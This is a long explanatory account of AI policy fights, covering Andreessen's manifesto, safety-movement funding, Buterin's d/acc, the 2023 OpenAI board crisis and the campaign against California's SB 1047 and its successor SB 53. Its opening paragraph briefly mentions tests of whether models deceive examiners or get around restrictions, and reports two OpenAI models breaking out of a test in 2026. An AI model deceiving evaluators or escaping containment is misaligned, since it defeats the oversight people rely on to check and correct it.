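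Andreessen is right that intelligence alone does not bring an animal's urge to survive or dominate. He also fairly asks what hypothesis people worried about AI are testing and what would prove them wrong. In 2023 they relied heavily on thought experiments, and the signatories of the pause letter wanted systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" without saying how anyone would measure it. But researchers can test parts of the hypothesis by checking whether a model deceives its examiners or gets around a restriction to finish a task. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test in 2026, and recognizing that did not require believing they were alive. Andreessen's own claim is less testable, because if machines cannot have goals by definition, nothing a machine does could prove him wrong.

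He also makes his opponents sound more extreme than most of them were, writing that they want bans, airstrikes on data centres and even nuclear war. Yudkowsky had argued in March 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre to enforce an international ban, but neither of the two public appeals called for military force.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for regulation with a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. Baptists make the moral case for laws that restrict alcohol sales because they sincerely believe drink is ruining society, while bootleggers support the same laws because they profit when legal competitors are shut down. In AI, Andreessen says, the Baptists are people who truly fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He adds that anyone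 paid a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

This argument had some basis in 2023. Two weeks before Altman signed the extinction statement, he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and OpenAI was better placed than almost any other company to obtain a licence. But OpenAI was also lobbying EU officials to soften the AI Act, so it did not always favour stricter rules.

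Andreessen's historical example is weaker. He points out that Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and that those banks are now much larger, but this does not show that the act caused their growth. A bootlegger in Yandle's sense profits from a law, but companies can also profit when a law is absent or weakened, as bankers have. The head of Silicon Valley Bank, which served much of the venture industry, had asked Congress to spare banks of its size from the strictest supervision. Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, and the bank failed in March 2023, three months before the essay appeared.

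Andreessen had a financial interest in AI. TIME, citing The Information, reported that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. His plan in the essay would put "no regulatory barriers" in the way of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Six months after the essay appeared, the firm led a large investment in Mistral, a French company that publishes such models. He discloses the connection at the end of the essay, where he says that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. But he never asks whether it should make readers suspicious of him, even though he is suspicious of researchers because of their university salaries. Critics soon raised the question. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the industry, noted that his firm had promoted cryptocurrency until that market collapsed, and said it was now promoting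 AI instead.

Some signatories of the pause letter also fail the test. In March 2023 OpenAI had the most capable model, and a halt above that level would have given its rivals six months to catch up. Mostaque and Leahy ran rival labs, and Musk was about to start one. The Meta executives who did not sign the extinction statement also had a commercial interest, because Meta was releasing its models for others to build on and strict rules could have stopped those releases. Hinton is harder to accuse of self-interest, because he left his job at Google that May so that he could speak freely about the danger.

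If the test disqualified everyone with something to gain, very few people who know the technology well could speak about it. Andreessen himself concedes that he has to answer the arguments, not just "impugn their motives".

### The donors behind AI safety

Andreessen was right that people worried about AI catastrophe had rich backers. The largest was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reducing risks from advanced AI, including about $5 million in 2022 for the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement six months later. Tallinn has funded many smaller groups. Sam Bankman-Fried was also a donor until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Prosecutors later showed that he had been spending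 his customers' money.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying for policy advisers in Washington. The foundation funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in federal departments and congressional offices and paid their salaries. Some worked for politicians drafting AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, and that the licensing rules favoured in these circles would protect companies the donors were close to.

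Horizon answered that it chose fellows for their expertise and did not require any particular opinion about AI, and Open Philanthropy described Horizon as an independent organisation. Outside groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades, because Congress employs few technical specialists. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund a separate set of AI fellows in the Senate. The reporting established who paid the advisers and where they worked. The donors probably expected the advisers to have some influence, but the reporting did not show that they changed any bill.

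Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Both could have profited if regulation held back Anthropic's competitors, which would make them what Andreessen calls bootleggers. Tallinn has acknowledged the tension in his investment, saying that it was good to have a company focused on safety but that it also meant one more lab building the technology. Moskovitz has since moved his shares into a nonprofit, so he has much less to gain personally.

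Their other actions fit the accusation less well. Tallinn signed a letter calling for a halt to the kind of training that Anthropic's value depended on, and both men were funding researchers worried about AI before Anthropic existed. A donor who wanted only to make money could have bought more shares and kept quiet. Even so, a foundation can narrow a debate without seeking profit. Young researchers know which questions attract grants, and when one funder dominates a field, people who disagree with it may get too little attention.

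### Whether delay costs lives

In the manifesto, Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it existed "a form of murder".

Caution can cause deaths, and Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. Governments feared it, so they built less of it and burned more coal. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. Politicians can easily ignore the people who die because a nuclear plant was cancelled, since these victims are hard to count and nobody mourns them as a group.

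But the same way of counting can support a pause. If AI were about to start saving a million lives a year, a six-month delay would mean half a million more deaths. With about 8 billion people in the world, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. Andreessen thinks that chance is already zero. His conclusion therefore depends on his argument about goals, and calling a delay murder does not strengthen it.

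This calculation does not justify confidence in a pause either, because nobody could show that six months would reduce the risk by 1 in 16,000, or at all. A pause might even increase the risk if less careful developers caught up. Amodei, who does fear a catastrophe, later said that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

The pause letter also covered much less than "any deceleration". Hospitals could have kept using AI to read scans, and biologists could have kept predicting protein shapes, because neither needed a chatbot more powerful than GPT-4. Andreessen's reasoning about "murder" would also apply to far more people than he intends. His own firm had a $600 million fund for video games, money that could have paid for medical research.

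The investors' argument holds up on one point, that anyone proposing a delay should estimate what would be lost by waiting. The pause letter promised a long "AI summer" in which humanity would enjoy the systems it already had, but it did not count those losses.

### China

Andreessen ends his essay with the danger he considers greatest, that China will dominate AI and spread its use for "authoritarian population control". He recommends the strategy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War: "We win, they lose." He argues that American companies should build as fast as they can and that the government should help them win everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

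China's record gives him some support. Its first rules for public chatbots, which took effect in August 2023, require the chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values". But the same rules made Chinese companies submit many products for a security assessment before release, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing would accept no restraint on its developers. Academics at Chinese institutions, including Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In November 2023 the Chinese government joined the United States, Britain and others in a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. None of this bound China to slow down, but it does show that some influential people there understood the worry.

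Reagan is also an odd model for someone who opposes all restraint. Reagan's strategy, which Andreessen admires, included both a military buildup and a 1987 treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each country inspect the other's sites.

His advice on China also conflicts with his claim, a few pages earlier, that nobody can restrict AI because it is only "math and code" and will spread like air. If that is true, Chinese companies will have AI whatever America does, and they can download the open-source models he wants to protect. In practice, the largest models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to restrict than mathematics. The United States had already limited sales of the best chips to China in October 2022. A government that can track chips to enforce those limits might also track them to verify a pause.

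He raises a real difficulty for a pause by American companies alone. The signatories of the pause letter recognised it when they asked for a verifiable pause that included every key developer, but they gave no method for verifying a pause in China.

### The list of enemies

The manifesto's most quoted passage is a list of enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. He claims that for sixty years a "mass demoralization campaign" has attacked technology under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The list also includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, which many of his critics oppose too.

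Andreessen's list includes people who have little in common. Trust and safety staff remove fraud and child abuse material from websites, and most of them have no opinion about superintelligence. Researchers who study biased algorithms often think talk of extinction is nonsense. By calling them all parts of one campaign, Andreessen avoids answering them separately.

Andreessen is hardest to follow on risk management, because venture investing depends on managing risk. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 startups. Ninety-five fail completely and five return $50 million each, so the fund turns $100 million into $250 million. The 95 failures matter little because none could lose more than $1 million. An investor who relies on this arithmetic has good reason to believe in "embracing variance", as Andreessen puts it. But this reasoning, like the e/acc founders' argument from variety,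 works only while no single failure can destroy everything.

Instead of footnotes, the manifesto lists "patron saints", including Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land. Another is Filippo Marinetti, the Italian Futurist whose manifesto Andreessen paraphrases and who later helped write the founding programme of Italian fascism. Vice made that connection its headline. Readers looking for hidden politics paid less attention to Bertrand Russell, also on the list, who spent much of his later life campaigning against the existential risk from nuclear weapons.

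Andreessen changed what he took from e/acc. Verdon and bayeslord had no special loyalty to biological humans, but Andreessen insists that the "techno-capital machine" works for people, and he hopes there will one day be 50 billion of them. He also leaves out the argument from entropy, and what remains is mostly free-market economics. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes him as putting into words what many executives already thought. On the first day of 2026, his firm rebroadcast a 2023 podcast in which he and Horowitz discuss the manifesto, so it evidently still values the text.

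### Buterin's alternative: speed up defence first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had made human life vastly better and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI might be an exception, and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at around 10 percent. He proposed "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration.

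Buterin's idea is to ask whether each technology helps attackers or defenders more. His example from geography is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so help its people govern themselves. He wanted inventors to deliberately give defenders a similar advantage. Better ventilation and faster vaccine development make pandemics less deadly, whether natural or deliberate. Secure software protects its users from criminals and governments. X's Community Notes adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree agree that the correction is helpful, which protects readers from falsehoods without giving a censor the power to remove posts.

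Andreessen also wanted to use AI to defend against hackers and pathogens, and he thought existing criminal law could deal with most other threats. He and Buterin disagreed about how fast defence should advance relative to attack. If each new model doubles the capabilities of both attackers and defenders, the defenders gain no advantage. Criminal law is also little help against an engineered disease, because a trial would take place only after people had died. Buterin therefore wanted defensive tools to arrive first, even if some other work had to wait.

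It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A program that finds software flaws can help thieves exploit them as well as help companies fix them, and vaccine research can reveal how a virus escapes vaccines. Investors may also underinvest in defence because some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, such as visitors to an office with clean air. Defences such as air filters also would not protect people from a machine that can outthink its makers. Buterin recognised this last problem and hoped that people would gradually merge with AI, for instance through devices that connect brains to computers, though many readers will find that hope more speculative than the danger.

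He was not neutral either, having given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. Accelerationists still received his essay warmly, perhaps because it gave engineers something to build.

### The OpenAI board crisis on X

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Users of X offered their own explanation over the weekend. In one reply that Fortune (2023) quoted, an accelerationist user claimed that effective altruists and doomers had planned it all along: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." The user advised companies to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly". David Sacks wanted OpenAI to bring Altman back, turn its controlling nonprofit into an ordinary company, and appoint a new board of founders and investors with "skin in the game".

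The accusation had some basis in fact. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and another, Tasha McCauley, had served on the board of an effective altruist charity. The directors also owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity and were not obliged to put investors first. Because they refused to explain themselves, people on X could judge them only by their affiliations.

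The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review and never released it in full, so it is not conclusive. But Toner, who had no reason to protect Altman, also described a loss of trust. She said on a podcast two months later that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

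Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the only employee among the four, confirmed in 2025 testimony for a lawsuit that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the material had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom nobody on X had described as an effective altruist.

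Safety was part of the dispute, as Toner also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Sutskever testified that during the crisis the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Toner had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Toner has disputed parts of his account. Accelerationists were therefore right that some directors cared more about the mission than about keeping the company intact, but the evidence does not support their claim that people who wanted to slow AI down had planned a takeover.

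More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The correction came with WilmerHale's findings almost four months later, too late to affect the outcome. By then, founders and investors had already drawn their own lesson about whom to keep off a board.

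## The campaign against California's SB 1047, 2024

Two weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Andreessen Horowitz published a letter urging President Biden to protect open-source AI. The signatories included Andreessen, Horowitz, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video game Doom. The firm also lobbied in Britain, where its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, prepared for a House of Lords inquiry, argued that academics could not afford to build large models and needed open ones to study. It warned that "overbearing regulations" could cause the West to lose its lead to China.

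Supporters of safety rules often call AI models black boxes because nobody can see why a model gives a particular answer. In both documents, the firm also told the governments that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". If that were true, anyone who downloaded an open model could inspect it for dangerous behaviour, much as programmers inspect ordinary code, and governments would have less reason to worry about its release.

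The claim was false, because researchers could explain only a small part of what happened inside a model. In May 2024 Anthropic published a partial map of the concepts inside one of its models, and Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the project, told The New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". By June, Carmack and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had admitted that the claim was wrong. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

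The firm also objected to Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The day after Axios published his remarks, Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which used the same threshold.

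### What the bill required

Three outside groups promoted Wiener's bill, SB 1047, as its "sponsors", the Californian term for this role: Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the extinction statement. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the bill's versions and shows that legislators amended it ten times. A criticism that was fair in April could therefore be wrong by August.

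The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further to adapt it, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the computing power.

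The bill required developers to protect a covered model from theft, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy of the plan before training the model. They then had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and other harms of similar severity. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

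The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and switching off every copy it controlled. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages.

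A startup with $5 million to spend on computing would have had none of a developer's duties under the final bill, whether it trained a new model or fine-tuned a covered one. If it rented chips at $2.50 an hour and each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, which was plausible in 2024, it could buy two million hours and perform about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. A new model trained on that budget would have used about one thirty-fifth of the computing power, and one twentieth of the cost, needed to make it a covered model. Fine-tuning a covered model would have used about a tenth of the computing power needed to make the startup a developer.

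In the spring, it was less certain which models the bill would cover. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an early draft also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, and it set no minimum cost. As training methods improved, a $5 million model might eventually have qualified. Founders who objected to that draft had a point, but Wiener had added the $100 million minimum by mid-June, when the largest part of the campaign began.

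In August he made further concessions, some of them on the advice of Anthropic, as Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, where he worked. The most important ones were these:

| | July 2024 | After the August amendments |
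|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that made a company a developer | 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost | The same, and more than $10 million |
| Report on compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement with no new criminal penalty |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", a common standard in negligence law |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
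| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

### The campaign

By about April, the pro-acceleration newsletter From the New World was attacking the bill, claiming it would "intentionally destroy" startups and open-source AI. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Online hostility "exploded" after the vote, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

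On 19 June Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with its partner Midha (2024), edited from its podcast. Midha told listeners to read the bill, call their representatives in the Assembly (the legislature's other house), and post on Twitter, where he said many legislators pay attention to people's opinions. The firm also launched stopsb1047.com, which had a letter that Californians could send to their representatives. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the site claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

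Garry Tan's Y Combinator wrote to the chairs of two Assembly committees and gathered signatures from founders. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed. Geek News Central (2024) quoted opponents warning that even a small movement of AI startups to other states could hurt California's budget, which depends on capital gains taxes. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, started a petition.

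On 1 July Wiener replied to both firms at length in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He complained about their letters, podcasts, website and posts, and said neither had offered a detailed proposal for improving the bill. He told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". A month later Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied with a 14-page letter (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024) that is much more careful than the podcast. Pirate Wires (2024) presented the letter as part of a wave of opposition from Silicon Valley, universities and Washington.

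### The threat of jail

In its most alarming claim, Y Combinator falsely said that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the bill at the time required developers to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. But people commit perjury only when they swear to something they know is false, so a founder who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it.

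Andreessen Horowitz's narrower claim, that the bill created criminal liability "in some cases", was accurate in June and July. Ramaswamy accepted that perjury requires knowledge of the facts, but he objected that company officers would have to swear to estimates of how bad a catastrophe might be and how likely their precautions were to fail. He expected lawyers to tell officers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the reports less useful. That forecast is reasonable, because companies already fill financial disclosures with remote risks. But no prosecutor could have convicted an officer merely for estimating badly.

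Midha went further on the podcast, saying developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly" be used for any of the dangers in the bill. The text that Ramaswamy criticized six weeks later required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Ramaswamy quoted those words and objected that they were vague, which is a different fault from demanding the impossible.

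The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in mid-August that Wiener had removed the perjury penalty. The change took away the campaign's most frightening argument but weakened the bill very little, since the attorney general could still sue and older laws on false documents still applied.

### Startups

Midha predicted that most startups would "simply have to relocate", but the bill would have imposed no duties on most startups. Ramaswamy argued that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and he pointed to several that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's threshold applied to spending on computing power for a single model. A startup could raise $150 million, spend half of it on salaries and the rest on several smaller models, and none of those models would come near the threshold.

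He also argued, wrongly, that the law would apply to anyone who changed a covered model in any way, because the bill set no minimum for "covered model derivatives". The bill placed duties on developers, and a company that made small changes to someone else's model would not have counted as one. The bill mentioned derivatives so that the original developer would consider how others might alter its model.

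Ramaswamy was right only about fine-tuning when he argued that cheaper computing would soon push many startups over the thresholds. For a newly trained model, cheaper computing would have the opposite effect, because the developer had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million. If the price of computing fell by four fifths, a $100 million training run would cost $20 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. But the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The August amendments fixed this by adding the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change.

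Nobody can test the forecast that companies would have left California, since the bill never took effect. Ramaswamy cited Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved headquarters or built major sites in other states. Wiener replied that the same prediction about the state's privacy law had been wrong. Ramaswamy also said that developers could avoid the bill by moving away, which conflicts with his argument that it was unconstitutional partly because it was not limited to companies with a connection to California.

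The bill could also have harmed startups indirectly, because many build products on large models that other companies train. Those companies might have raised prices or held back a release because of the new rules, or a court might have ordered one of them to withdraw a model that a startup relied on. These harms were probably small compared with those the campaign described.

Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", but Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it. Opposition from the three companies best placed to capture the law weakens Midha's claim but does not disprove it, because rules can entrench large companies that never asked for them.

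### Open models

Midha said that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed" under the bill. But no open model available in the summer of 2024 was large enough for the bill to cover. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest that Meta had released, was trained with less than half of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so researchers could have kept downloading and modifying it.

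The argument over the shutdown requirement was more evenly balanced. If a developer had to be able to switch off every copy of its model, it could never publish one, because it cannot control copies on other people's computers. Wiener said the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. Ramaswamy, the firm's lawyer, pointed out that the July text included that limit in the clause on modified versions but not in the clause on the original model. Legislators put it in both clauses of the final version. Wiener had probably always meant the limit to apply to both, but Ramaswamy had found a real drafting flaw.

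The most serious concern was about future open models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and cut off customers who misuse it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't stop them from training its safeguards away. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, made this point and said the bill would penalize companies for opening up their models.

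Under the final bill, developers had to consider such modifications before releasing a model. In effect, they could release a very large open model only if it was reasonably safe without its safeguards. They were not responsible for information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, or for harm that their model had not materially helped to cause. If future models were harmless, Meta could have released them after some testing. The bill would probably have stopped the release of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, as supporters intended.

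The bill could have ended the release of the most powerful open models, though it would not have ended open-source AI altogether. Wiener therefore overstated his case when he wrote that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development". Whether ending those releases would have been a loss depends on how dangerous the most powerful models become.

### Critics without a venture fund

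The bill also had opponents outside venture capital. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected that it dealt with hypothetical disasters and neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) listed nine other bills before the California legislature that addressed many of those harms. He explained that California usually considers such proposals separately, while Congress often combines them.

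Lofgren also said the bill relied on safety standards that did not yet exist. Wiener answered that the federal standards institute had published a detailed draft, but conceded that it had not issued final guidance. Lofgren was right that developers would have had to guess what testing a court would accept as adequate. Wiener's best reply was that governments would never regulate a fast-changing technology if they waited until every standard was settled.

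Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", wrote in an opinion article that the bill would harm American innovation. She spoke with an academic's authority, but she was also a founder of World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024) and counted Andreessen Horowitz among its investors. She and the venture firm therefore shared a financial interest, though this does not show that she wrote the article for the firm's benefit.

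The critics also relied on each other's authority. According to Lovely in *Lies and deception*, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited Li and several members of Congress in opposing the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other politicians in its own letter. Lovely considered some of the original claims false and thought OpenAI had added few arguments of its own. Each new opponent made the bill look more controversial, even when they repeated an earlier objection.

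### The supporters' claims

Wiener repeatedly said that the bill did not apply to startups, which was true of almost all of them because they spend too little on training. But the bill contained no exemption for startups, and Anthropic and xAI, both young companies with venture backing, could each spend $100 million on a model.

His account of liability was also wrong. In his July letter he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Calvin's summary of the August amendments shows that developers could previously face penalties for violations that harmed nobody. Even the final bill allowed penalties for an imminent threat and for harm much smaller than a catastrophe.

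Wiener told both firms that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Its definition of a developer did not mention California, so Ramaswamy described the text more accurately than Wiener did. Courts might still have applied the definition only to developers doing business in the state, because states have limited power over what happens elsewhere.

Supporters also made the duties sound lighter than they were. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, wrote that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. His summary left out the yearly audits and the rule against releasing an unreasonably risky model. Wiener correctly said that the largest companies had already promised to test their models, but breaking that promise to the White House did not expose them to a lawsuit.

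Some supporters also had a financial interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Opponents pointed out that a law requiring tests and audits could bring Gray Swan customers. Hendrycks removed the conflict by giving up his shares in July 2024, though he might have expected the objection before his organisation's political arm sponsored the bill.

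The supporters' errors were generally smaller. They understated how demanding the bill would have been for the few companies it covered, while the campaign against it told thousands of founders to fear rules that would not have applied to them.

### The votes and the polls

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to the official totals listed by FastDemocracy. Senator Scott Wiener's office had first announced an Assembly vote of 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and a Senate vote of 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition had grown since May, but the campaign had failed to stop the bill in the legislature.

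*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, claimed that polls had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047. In late August the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70 percent of Californians in support and 13 percent against. Its pollsters described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if they failed to take precautions and their models caused catastrophic harm. They mentioned none of the bill's costs, and few people would oppose a bill described that way.

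In a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, 28 percent supported it and 46 percent were against. In its question, the Chamber warned of orders from state bureaucrats, fines of tens of millions of dollars on small startups, and jobs leaving the state. The part about small startups was wrong, and many respondents were therefore rejecting an inaccurate description of the bill.

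Most Californians had probably never heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them, and their answers depended heavily on the description. The polls show that people like the idea of safety tests for powerful AI but not of punishing small companies. A fairer question would have included the bill's thresholds, its main duties and one serious argument from each side.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill used a model's size and cost to decide whether to regulate it. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic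 functions" of a large system.

Midha had made some of these arguments in June. He had compared computing power to the amount of steel in a car, which is a poor measure of what the car can do, and wanted the law to regulate dangerous uses instead of models. Newsom also wanted more attention to how companies use AI, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public.

But Newsom's point about small models suggests a law that covers more models, including some built by startups, whereas Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Newsom also rejected two of the campaign's favourite positions. Midha had called the safety concerns "largely science fiction", and Newsom wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Ramaswamy had argued that existing law dealt with many of the risks and that California was overstepping its powers, but Newsom thought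 a California-only approach might be justified and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to act.

His message does not mention jail, China, open-source AI or companies leaving the state. However, less than two weeks earlier, he had said at a conference that such a law might have a chilling effect on open-source developers. The campaign may therefore have influenced him more than his message indicates, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Pelosi were also pressing him, and there is no public evidence of whose arguments persuaded him.

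Newsom's complaint that the bill regulated even basic functions does not fit the technology well. The same general-purpose model may help one person write a recipe and another design a pathogen, and its developer cannot isolate the dangerous part for testing. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, and that the governor's office could have raised these objections in time to amend it.

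### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other experts would help California develop new rules. This gave one of the bill's best-known opponents a leading part in replacing it. But the group did not recommend leaving the industry alone, and in 2025 Senator Scott Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its work. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as requiring the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and as protecting employees who raise concerns.

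Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law leaves out the provisions that the campaign had fought hardest, including the shutdown requirement and the rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also does not require yearly outside audits. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, much less than SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that was expensive to train.

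SB 53 still identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which protects startups more directly than a limit on training costs. Newsom signed SB 53 even though he had earlier objected to rules based on the size of a model. The investors had helped prevent a law that could block a release, but California now required the largest developers to explain their precautions. The federal government would soon try to override such state laws.

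## Podcasts, private chats and the move into party politics, 2024 to January 2025

In the summer of 2024, while their firm was fighting SB 1047 in Sacramento, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were deciding which presidential candidate to support. In late 2023 they had announced that the firm's partners would start giving money to politicians who favoured new technology. According to Puck, the two founders, their partner Chris Dixon and their spouses supplied all the money for the firm's first political committee, Keep Startups in America.

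### The Little Tech Agenda

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy "the #1 threat" to startups. They complained that regulators had bullied cryptocurrency companies and were beginning to do the same to AI companies, that officials who disliked certain startups pressed banks to drop them, and that antitrust agencies stopped large companies from buying small ones. They also objected to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. They blamed much of this on the fact that big companies had always lobbied in Washington and startups had not.

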